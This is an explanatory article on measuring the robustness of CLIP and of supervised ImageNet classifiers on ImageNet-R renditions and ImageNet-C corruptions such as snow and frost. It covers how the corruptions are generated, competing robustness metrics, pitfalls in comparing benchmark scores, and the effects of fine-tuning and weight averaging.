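# How accurate CLIP-style classifiers are on ImageNet-R renditions and ImageNet-C corruptions such as snow and frost

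## What is being tested, and how is lost accuracy measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "goldfinch" or "lighthouse". Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version most of them use has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and a validation set of 50,000 for testing. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's top-ranked label is correct.

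A classifier that recognises goldfinches in ImageNet photographs may fail on a cartoon goldfinch, or on the same photographs with computer-generated snow added. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust if it keeps most of its accuracy despite the shift. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C have become standard test sets for measuring robustness. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as cartoons, paintings, toys and sculptures, rather than ordinary photographs of them. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs that a program has corrupted with effects such as snow, frost, fog, blur and noise.

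Until 2021, nearly every classifier researchers tested on these datasets had been trained on ImageNet itself. That year OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet and can sort images into classes without labelled examples of them. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained classifiers is much larger on renditions than on corruptions. The apparent size of this difference depends a good deal on how lost accuracy is calculated and on details of the test that are easy to overlook.

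### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and image and text embeddings have the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

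The encoders are trained contrastively, which means they learn which text belongs to which image by comparing correct pairs with mismatched ones. At each step, the training program takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP), computes an embedding for every image and text, and scales each embedding to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. For vectors of length 1, this is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These scores form an N × N grid, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and, at CLIP's batch size, more than a billion mismatches everywhere else. The program trains the encoders to identify the right text for each image (the rows) and the right image for each text (the columns), adjusting both so that true pairs score higher and mismatches lower. This training does not use ImageNet's 1.28 million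 labelled training images.

Once the encoders exist, building a classifier takes no further training. The user puts each class name into a prompt template, a sentence such as "a photo of a {class}", and passes the sentences through the text encoder. That yields one vector per class. To classify an image, the program embeds it and looks for the class vector that it is most similar to. In the notation of Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, lightly adapted, with $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $T(c)$ for the template filled in with class $c$:

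$$w_c = \frac{g(T(c))}{\lVert g(T(c)) \rVert}, \qquad z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}, \qquad s_c = z^\top w_c$$

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, s_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(\kappa\, s_j)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the image and class $c$. The second line is a scaled softmax, which turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. CLIP learned the scale $\kappa$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. At that scale, small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. For example, with $\kappa$ = 100, hypothetical similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 for three classes give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and almost 0%. But $\kappa$ multiplies every similarity equally, so it never changes which class ranks first. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so snow lowers accuracy only when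 it moves an image's embedding far enough that a wrong class becomes more similar to the image than the right one.

A classifier of this kind, built from class names with no labelled images of the test task, is a zero-shot classifier. The contrast is with a supervised classifier, which learns from images with fixed class labels. Its last layer computes

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(v_c^\top h(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(v_j^\top h(x) + b_j)}$$

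where $h(x)$ is the network's internal description of the image, and the weights $v_c$ and offsets $b_c$ are numbers that training fitted to labelled examples of each class. The two formulas are close relatives. As Radford and colleagues point out, CLIP's version is also a linear classifier, only with unit-length weights and no offsets, and the text encoder writes the weights.

A user can change a zero-shot classifier's list of classes simply by embedding other names. A supervised ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, so anyone testing it on 200 classes has to decide what to do with the other 800. The wording of the text also affects a zero-shot classifier's accuracy, which it cannot do for a supervised classifier. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" fits both. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of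 a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

With these aids, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used supervised network. Much of the interest in CLIP's robustness comes from this match, because if two classifiers trained very differently do equally well on ordinary photographs, general competence can't explain any difference between them on altered pictures.

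### ImageNet-R

ImageNet's original labellers were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R to cover the kinds of images this rule excluded. It has 30,000 images in 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Most of the images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team searched for class names paired with kinds of rendition, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The renditions included art, graffiti, embroidery, origami, plush objects, tattoos and video games. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then picked out the images that showed the object, and graduate students checked by hand that each remaining image had the right label and fitted only one. The team also added line drawings from an older collection, after removing mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and an incorrect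 "pirate ship" class.

The team chose 200 classes, preferring those with plenty of renditions (strawberries are easier to find in art than radiators) and avoiding those that can't be told apart in a drawing, such as ImageNet's Norwich and Norfolk terriers. The stated aim was for mistakes to be egregious. This makes the test cleaner, but it also makes the 200 classes easier to classify than ImageNet as a whole, even in photographs, which affects the calculations below.

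ImageNet-R images have no matching originals in ImageNet. A photograph of a plush goldfinch, for example, shows a different object in a different setting from ImageNet's photographs of goldfinches. The accuracy lost on ImageNet-R therefore includes the effects of both the change of medium and any other differences between the two collections, such as framing and background.

### ImageNet-C, and how its snow and frost are made

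Every image in ImageNet-C is a corrupted copy of a clean photograph from the ImageNet validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to each photograph, at five levels of severity from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong).

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
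| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million pictures, covering all 1,000 classes. Some papers count 19 corruptions because they include four extras (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) provided for developing methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure accuracy on corruptions that were not in the training data.

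Researchers often call ImageNet-C a synthetic distribution shift, because a program modified existing images, and ImageNet-R a natural one, because its images are as people made them. Corrupting an image in ImageNet-C leaves the object, pose, background and label the same, so any loss of accuracy is due to the corruption. However, how realistic the corruption looks depends on the code that generates it.

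That code is short enough to follow line by line. An adapted copy in the software library YAMLE shows how it makes snow:

1. For every pixel, draw a random brightness from a bell curve. The result is a sheet of grey static.
2. Enlarge the sheet, so that single-pixel specks grow into flakes.
3. Set everything below a cut-off to zero, which leaves only the bright flakes.
4. Smear the flakes along one random downward direction, like falling snow in a slow exposure.
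5. Bleach the photograph by mixing it with a much lighter, greyer version of itself.
6. Add the flakes to the bleached photograph, and then add the same flakes again, turned through 180 degrees.

Frost is simpler to add. The program picks one of five stored pictures of ice, cuts out a random patch the size of the photograph and adds it to the photograph pixel by pixel, with one weight for the patch and another for the photograph. (The file list has six pictures, but the code never picks the last one.) The ice is an overlay, so the object behind it is the same as in the clean photograph. *VITA* (2022), a paper on training classifiers for unfamiliar images, wrongly describes the frost images as taken through frosted windows or lenses.

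Severity changes the numbers that go into these steps. For images of ImageNet's size they are:

| Severity | Snow: average of the static | Snow: enlargement | Snow: cut-off | Snow: spread of the smear | Snow: weight of the unbleached photo | Frost: weight of the photo | Frost: weight of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
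| 3 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

As frost severity increases, the photograph generally gets less weight and the ice gets more. The two weights always add up to more than 1, so the picture gets brighter overall and its light parts reach maximum brightness. At severity 5, wherever the ice is pure white, any part of the photograph above about 42% of full brightness also turns white and loses its detail.

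Snow changes less regularly with severity. The flakes are larger at severity 1 than at severity 2, largest at severity 4, and smaller again at severity 5, where they are also smeared further. The bleaching increases most steadily. According to the formula in the code, it turns neutral greys above about 82% brightness pure white at severity 1, before any flakes are added, and those above about 63% at severity 5. A severity 5 snow image is therefore largely an overexposed photograph with streaks on it. The code also doesn't account for distance or for what the picture shows, so the flakes are equally thick in front of near and far objects, indoors and outdoors, and never settle on anything.

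The other two corruptions in the weather group are fog and brightness. Fog overlays a randomly generated cloud pattern on the image, much as frost is overlaid. Brightness makes the image lighter. An average over "weather" therefore includes an easy corruption that most people would not think of as weather.

### Four ways to state the loss

Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered ImageNet validation images, and $A_{\text{shift}}$ for accuracy on the renditions or the corrupted images. The obvious measure is the accuracy drop, in percentage points:

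$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{shift}}$$

Another is retained accuracy, the fraction that survives:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{A_{\text{shift}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The drop in accuracy and the share of accuracy retained can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust. In an invented example, model A falls from 80% on clean images to 40% on snowy ones, and model B falls from 60% to 27%. B has the smaller drop, 33 points against 40, but A retains half of its accuracy and B only 45%. The drop favours weak classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores 0.1% on both kinds of image, so it has no drop at all. It also retains 100% of its accuracy, so the second measure doesn't fix that case, though it is fairer between classifiers that work. For someone who only needs labels for snowy pictures, the accuracy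 on those pictures matters more than either measure, and A is the better choice because it labels 40% of them correctly, compared with 27% for B.

What both measures leave out is how much loss one should have expected. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images tends to rise with clean accuracy, and the relation is regular enough to fit a curve through. Taori and colleagues used that curve as a baseline in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Effective robustness is the height of a classifier above it:

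$$\rho = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ImageNet-trained models of the same clean accuracy typically reach. Suppose, still inventing, that the curve predicts 45% for a model with A's clean accuracy and 20% for one with B's:

| Invented model | Clean | Shifted | Drop | Retained | Predicted by the curve | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
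| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| B | 60% | 27% | 33 points | 45% | 20% | +7 points |

Model B looks better again on this measure because it is more accurate on the shifted test than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the standard test. Most statements that CLIP is unusually robust are based on this measure, effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) explains that, on natural shifts, the amount of training data alone does not affect it. Training the same model on a random part of the same data lowers its accuracy on both tests, but the model stays on the same curve, so its effective robustness does not change. A high value therefore points to a difference in the kind of training data or in the training method. However, $\beta$ depends on which models were used to fit it, so values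 from papers with different baselines can't be ranked together. A positive value also doesn't mean high accuracy, as model B shows.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, use both effective robustness and what they call relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on shifted images between a model and an altered version of it. A classifier can score well on effective robustness and badly on relative robustness if its accuracy on shifted images is higher than its standard ImageNet accuracy would predict but lower than the other version's.

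ImageNet-C has a measure of its own, the mean corruption error or mCE, and this one counts mistakes, so lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others. To even them out, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

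AlexNet scores 100 by definition, because each score is a ratio to AlexNet's error rate. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 overall in 2019, with 78 for snow and 75 for frost. Similar scores can correspond to very different accuracies. *VITA* lists AlexNet's error as 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 60.7% under JPEG compression. ResNet-50 scored 80 and 77 on these two corruptions, so it labelled about 29% of the noisy images correctly and about 53% of the JPEG-compressed ones. The division also gives the corruptions unequal weight. Cutting the error rate by 10 points lowers the score by 16 points for JPEG compression and by 11 for Gaussian noise.

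There is a variant, the relative mCE, which first subtracts the clean error on both sides:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

On a scale where AlexNet's accuracy drop is 100, ResNet-50's drop was 105.0. ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet, but it lost slightly more accuracy under corruption because it started from a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. The conflict between models A and B therefore also occurs with real networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from it that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50, although every raw score had improved.

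### When two scores can stand side by side

Papers on CLIP report dozens of numbers under the names ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, but many are not comparable, usually for reasons given in an appendix.

The most serious mistake is to compare accuracy over different numbers of classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 classes, so clean accuracy should be measured on the same 200. Hendrycks and colleagues did this and found that their ResNet-50 classified 92.1% of the ordinary photographs correctly and 36.1% of the renditions, a drop of 56 points. Wang and colleagues match the classes in their summary plots, but their main results table puts accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes next to accuracy on ImageNet-R. For a supervised ResNet-50, those figures are 76.1% and 35.1%, a drop of only 41 points. The two papers' scores on renditions agree to within about a point, so nearly all of the 15-point difference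 between the drops comes from the choice of clean images. In the same table, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder scores 59.9% on ImageNet and 60.5% on ImageNet-R, because 200 well-separated classes are easier than 1,000. The label "ImageNet-200" doesn't guarantee a matched comparison either. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the photographs in ImageNet-R's 200 classes, but according to the data release *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)* (2023) it is also another name for Tiny ImageNet, a separate dataset of much smaller images.

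ImageNet-C scores depend on which severity levels are tested. The mCE covers all five, and Wang and colleagues also average over the five. Others test only the strongest level, such as Huang and colleagues, whose main example of a shift is frost at severity 5. If a hypothetical classifier scored 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% at the five levels, one paper could correctly report 50% and another 30%. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies ways of steering image embeddings, limits its ImageNet-C experiments to Gaussian noise and shot noise at severity 4. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage there often hides the object. This is reasonable for its purpose, but the results don't measure accuracy on snow and aren't comparable with a mean over 15 corruptions.

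The prompt also affects accuracy. Using 80 templates instead of one raises accuracy on clean ImageNet by 3.5 points, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method. Comparing two zero-shot classifiers therefore requires the same templates for both, and measuring an accuracy drop requires the same templates on both test sets.

Testing on a subset of the images makes the measured accuracy less precise. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which predates ImageNet-C, used 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, ten from each class, to save computing time. For an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 1 point either way. The margin is about 3 points with 1,000 images and less than half a point with the full 50,000. Comparing two classifiers on the same images reduces the margin, but a 2-point lead on 1,000 images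 is weak evidence if the classifiers were tested on different samples.

Part of the best 2021 CLIP model's measured drop in accuracy may come from image resolution rather than from corruptions such as snow. The model takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, but the released ImageNet-C images are only 224 × 224. They have to be enlarged, so they contain less detail than the clean photographs can. The severity scale also depends on image size. In YAMLE's copy of the code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a strength of 0.10 for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10-C, a smaller related test. On the scale for ImageNet-size images, a strength of 0.10 would fall between severities 1 and 2.

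Accuracy on ImageNet-C also depends on whether the corrupted images are loaded from the released files or generated in memory. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the released images as lightly compressed JPEGs after adding the snow or other corruption. Researchers who run the corruption code themselves and feed the result straight to the classifier skip this compression, which makes their test easier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found the released files "significantly harder" than the same corruptions applied in memory. Taori and colleagues list "in memory" and "on disk" versions of both snow and frost as separate tests. The instructions that come with the data, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend the stored files so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

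Some re-created versions of ImageNet-C differ from the original. According to MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* documentation, the snow and motion-blur code was rewritten to remove a Linux-only component. YAMLE also replaced the motion blur, which changes how the snowflakes smear, and its published frost function stops with an error on any image larger than 64 pixels a side. TensorFlow offers a regenerated ImageNet-C whose version notes record a correction to the order of cropping and resizing. Each change may be small, but two papers that report accuracy on "ImageNet-C snow" may have tested on different versions of the corruption, so a gap of a point or two between them is weak evidence that one classifier is better.

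## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on renditions?

A classifier trained only on ImageNet typically loses more than half of its accuracy when the pictures change from photographs to cartoons, toys and sculptures. After measuring a 56-point drop for their ResNet-50 in 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways of reducing it. Converted from error rates to accuracies, some of their results were:

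| ResNet-50 trained with | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points | 39% |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 points | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points | 42% |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 points | 46% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 points | 44% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 points | 46% |
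| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 points | 51% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labelled images in about 21,000 classes, raised accuracy on renditions by only one percentage point.

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, did better. Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks. AugMix combines simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network whose internal calculations have been randomly altered, which distorts the photograph but leaves it recognisable. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on renditions by almost 11 points with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs, but the network still mislabelled more than half of the renditions.

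Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes computed to cause mistakes. The classifier trained this way has the smallest drop in the table but also the lowest accuracy on renditions, so ranking classifiers by their drop favours a weak one here.

### CLIP against supervised classifiers

The 2021 CLIP paper compared its best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101, a supervised network with the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP scored 88.9%, a lead of 51 points.

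CLIP lost at most 11 points, which would be its drop if it had labelled every photograph of the 200 classes correctly. The ResNet-101 probably lost about 55 points, assuming its accuracy on the photographs was between the 92.1% of the ResNet-50 and the 93.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for the deeper ResNet-152.

CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R was the second largest of its gains on five ImageNet-related tests. Schmidt (2023), in *Distribution shift, multimodal models*, puts it at 51 points, compared with 6, 40, 35 and 74 points on the other four. The 6-point gain is on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own. The only larger gain, 74 points, is on ImageNet-A, which is a special case because its builders filled it with photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so a ResNet-101 starts close to zero there.

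Still, the two networks had little in common besides their ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model was a large vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and computes how they relate to one another. ResNets are an older design that passes small filters over the image. Some of the 51 points could therefore come from a bigger or better image encoder rather than from CLIP's training.

A benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in March 2024 instead pairs each of four supervised classifiers with a CLIP model that has the same type of image encoder. Two pairs are ResNets and two are vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, where the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels). The benchmark tests CLIP zero-shot, with the usual 80 prompt templates.

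| Image encoder | ImageNet, supervised | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet-R, supervised | ImageNet-R, CLIP | CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 59.85% | 35.05% | 60.51% | 25.5 points |
| ResNet-101 | 76.20% | 62.32% | 37.70% | 68.01% | 30.3 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.73% | 63.40% | 44.69% | 69.29% | 24.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 66.94% | 50.89% | 77.82% | 26.9 points |

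In every pair, CLIP scores 14 to 17 points lower than the supervised model on ImageNet and 25 to 30 points higher on renditions. The weakest CLIP model in the table is almost 10 points more accurate on renditions than the strongest supervised model, although it is 24 points less accurate on ImageNet.

CLIP's lead falls from 51 points to 30 when both models are ResNet-101s. The other 21 points are the difference between CLIP's ResNet-101 and the best CLIP model of 2021. The 51-point lead was the relevant figure for someone choosing among the available models, but the 30-point lead is a better estimate of how much CLIP's training adds to a given network's accuracy.

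The supervised ResNet-101's 76.20% and 37.70% need checking against other sources. Both figures match the CLIP paper's, while Wang and colleagues' own table of ImageNet-C results gives the network's clean accuracy as 77.37%. They probably took the row from the CLIP paper, in which case it doesn't independently confirm those figures.

The clean accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 also differs between their tables, at 66.94% in one and 68.43% in the other. The higher figure is probably right, because *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists a zero-shot CLIP model with 68.3% on ImageNet and otherwise nearly identical scores. Its ImageNet-R figures, 77.6% and 69.3%, are also within about 0.2 points of the two vision transformers' scores, so the CLIP results in the rendition comparison look reliable.

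### Were the supervised vision transformers trained only on ImageNet?

Wang and colleagues describe their supervised models as trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, but this is doubtful for the two vision transformers because they are more accurate than models trained this way usually are. Their ViT-B/16 reaches 84.2% and their ViT-B/32 reaches 78.7%. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) trained the same two architectures from scratch on ImageNet and reached 80% and 75%.

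The difference is much wider on shifted images. Crabbé and colleagues average accuracy over five tests: ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions and places). Averaging Wang and colleagues' scores over the same five allows a direct comparison:

| Supervised model | Average in Wang and colleagues | Average in Crabbé and colleagues |
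|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31% | 30% |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 31% |
| ViT-B/32 | 45% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | 53% | 41% |

The ResNet results agree to within about 2 points, but the vision transformer results differ by 10 and 12 points. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues' vision transformers were pretrained on a larger labelled dataset, such as ImageNet-21K, before training on ImageNet. Larger input images could also explain part of the difference.

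If so, CLIP's 27-point lead with ViT-B/16 probably understates its lead over a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 pair is the safer comparison between CLIP and plain ImageNet training.

### Why CLIP can score higher on renditions than on ImageNet

All four CLIP models in Wang and colleagues' table score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, not because cartoons are easier for CLIP to classify than photographs.

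Wang and colleagues count only predictions among the classes that a test covers. For ImageNet-R, that means the classifier picks the best of 200 classes instead of the best of 1,000. In the notation used earlier, with $s_c$ for the similarity between an image and class $c$, and $R$ for the 200 classes, the prediction changes from

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{1, \dots, 1000\}} s_c \qquad \text{to} \qquad \hat{c}_R = \arg\max_{c \in R} s_c$$

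Cutting the list from 1,000 classes to 200 can raise a classifier's accuracy on a given set of images but never lower it. If the right class scores higher than the other 999, it also scores higher than the 199 that remain, so a correct answer stays correct. A wrong answer can become correct if the class that outscored the right one is removed. For example, suppose CLIP ranks "brambling", another finch, first and "goldfinch" second for a cartoon of a goldfinch. If brambling is removed, CLIP's answer becomes goldfinch.

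The 200 classes are also easy to tell apart, which helps accuracy. Restricting the test to them raises a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 16 points. CLIP benefits in a similar way, and its gain is larger than its loss on renditions. The ResNet-50 loses 56 points on renditions, far more than it gains.

None of this reduces CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R itself, where both classifiers choose among the same classes.

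### What further training on ImageNet does

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than a good supervised classifier, so an obvious next step is to train it on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The method that takes the least compute is a linear probe, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains new class weights on its embeddings to replace the ones the text encoder generated.

The CLIP paper tried this in 2021 with its best model. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. ImageNet-R accuracy fell more, from 88.9% to 84.2%, according to the CLIP paper's scores as listed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). That was the largest fall of the five tests those scores cover. Accuracy on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, rose by 5.8 points, which raised the average.

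A linear probe changes only the class weights that CLIP compares an image's embedding with, so a cartoon goldfinch has the same embedding before and after. The 4.7 points lost on renditions therefore come entirely from replacing class weights based on text with weights fitted to photographs.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, uses a linear probe to test what it calls the "cheating hypothesis", the idea that ordinary classifiers do well on a benchmark because they trained for it, like a student who has studied only past exam papers. Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features for ImageNet raised its accuracy there by almost 10 points but did not improve its average accuracy across seven robustness tests.

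That fits the hypothesis, but fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels can't be the main reason supervised classifiers fail on renditions. After training on all of ImageNet's labels, the probe still labelled 84.2% of renditions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the ResNet-101. Most of the difference must come from the image encoder, which learned from different pictures.

Fine-tuning the whole network does more damage. Wortsman and colleagues trained every weight of the same CLIP model on ImageNet and compared the result with their own runs of the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe:

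| Version of the best 2021 CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 89.0% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Compared with the linear probe, full fine-tuning gains one point on ImageNet but loses another 5.5 points on renditions, which looks like a poor tradeoff for anyone who expects to classify images of cartoons or toys.

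ImageNet accuracy is also a poor indicator of this loss. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/16) at two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Someone who chose the settings by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily pick the worse model for renditions.

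### Lower robustness with higher accuracy

Fine-tuning doesn't always lower accuracy on shifted images. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models that differed in image encoder and pretraining data, and averaged each model's accuracy over the five shifted tests. OpenAI's models gained 10 to 16 points on ImageNet and lost 1 to 5 points on the shifted average. That average didn't change for several models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and it rose for the weakest models.

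What fell in general was effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy achieve. Crabbé and colleagues fitted the baseline for this average as a straight line on a logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\left(x / (1-x)\right)$:

$$\operatorname{logit}\left(\beta(A)\right) = 0.76 \, \operatorname{logit}(A) - 1.49$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $\beta(A)$ is the expected average accuracy on the five shifted tests. Take zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16, which scores 68% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.68 is 0.75, the formula turns that into −0.92, and converting back gives an expected accuracy of 29%. The model actually reaches 60%, so its effective robustness is 31 points. The same calculation for other models gives:

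| Model | ImageNet | Shifted average | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68% | 60% | 29% | 31 points |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81% | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| YFCC-15M CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 69% | 30% | 29% | 1 point |

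The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 keeps about half of CLIP's effective robustness. Its accuracy on shifted images is 14 points higher than that of a network of the same design trained from scratch, although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

The ResNet-50 in the last two rows was trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of its effective robustness but raises its accuracy on shifted images by 12 points. The fine-tuned version is the more useful classifier, even though researchers in this field would describe it as less robust. A reported loss of robustness after fine-tuning therefore may not mean that accuracy on the shifted images fell.

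These are averages over five tests, and the drop on renditions alone may be larger. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average and 9 on ImageNet-R.

### Averaging the two sets of weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to keep most of the gains from fine-tuning without the losses. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the zero-shot model with those of the fine-tuned one:

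$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the full set of weights of the zero-shot model, including the class weights produced by the text encoder, and $\theta_1$ is the same set after fine-tuning. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure zero-shot) to 1 (pure fine-tuned). Mixing the weights gives a single network of the original size, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

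| Version of the best 2021 CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 89.0% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Equal average of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Equal average of zero-shot and linear probe | 83.7% | 89.6% |

WiSE-FT's equal average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models is more accurate than either model on both tests. On renditions, it is only 0.4 points better than the zero-shot model, so it mostly recovers the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy is 10 points above the zero-shot model's.

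Accuracy on ImageNet-R reaches 90.3% with the best value of $\alpha$ for renditions. Wortsman and colleagues found that value by looking at the test results, which someone preparing a classifier for unknown pictures can't do. The fairer figure is the 89.4% from an equal average ($\alpha$ = 0.5), which they recommend when nothing is known about the images to be classified.

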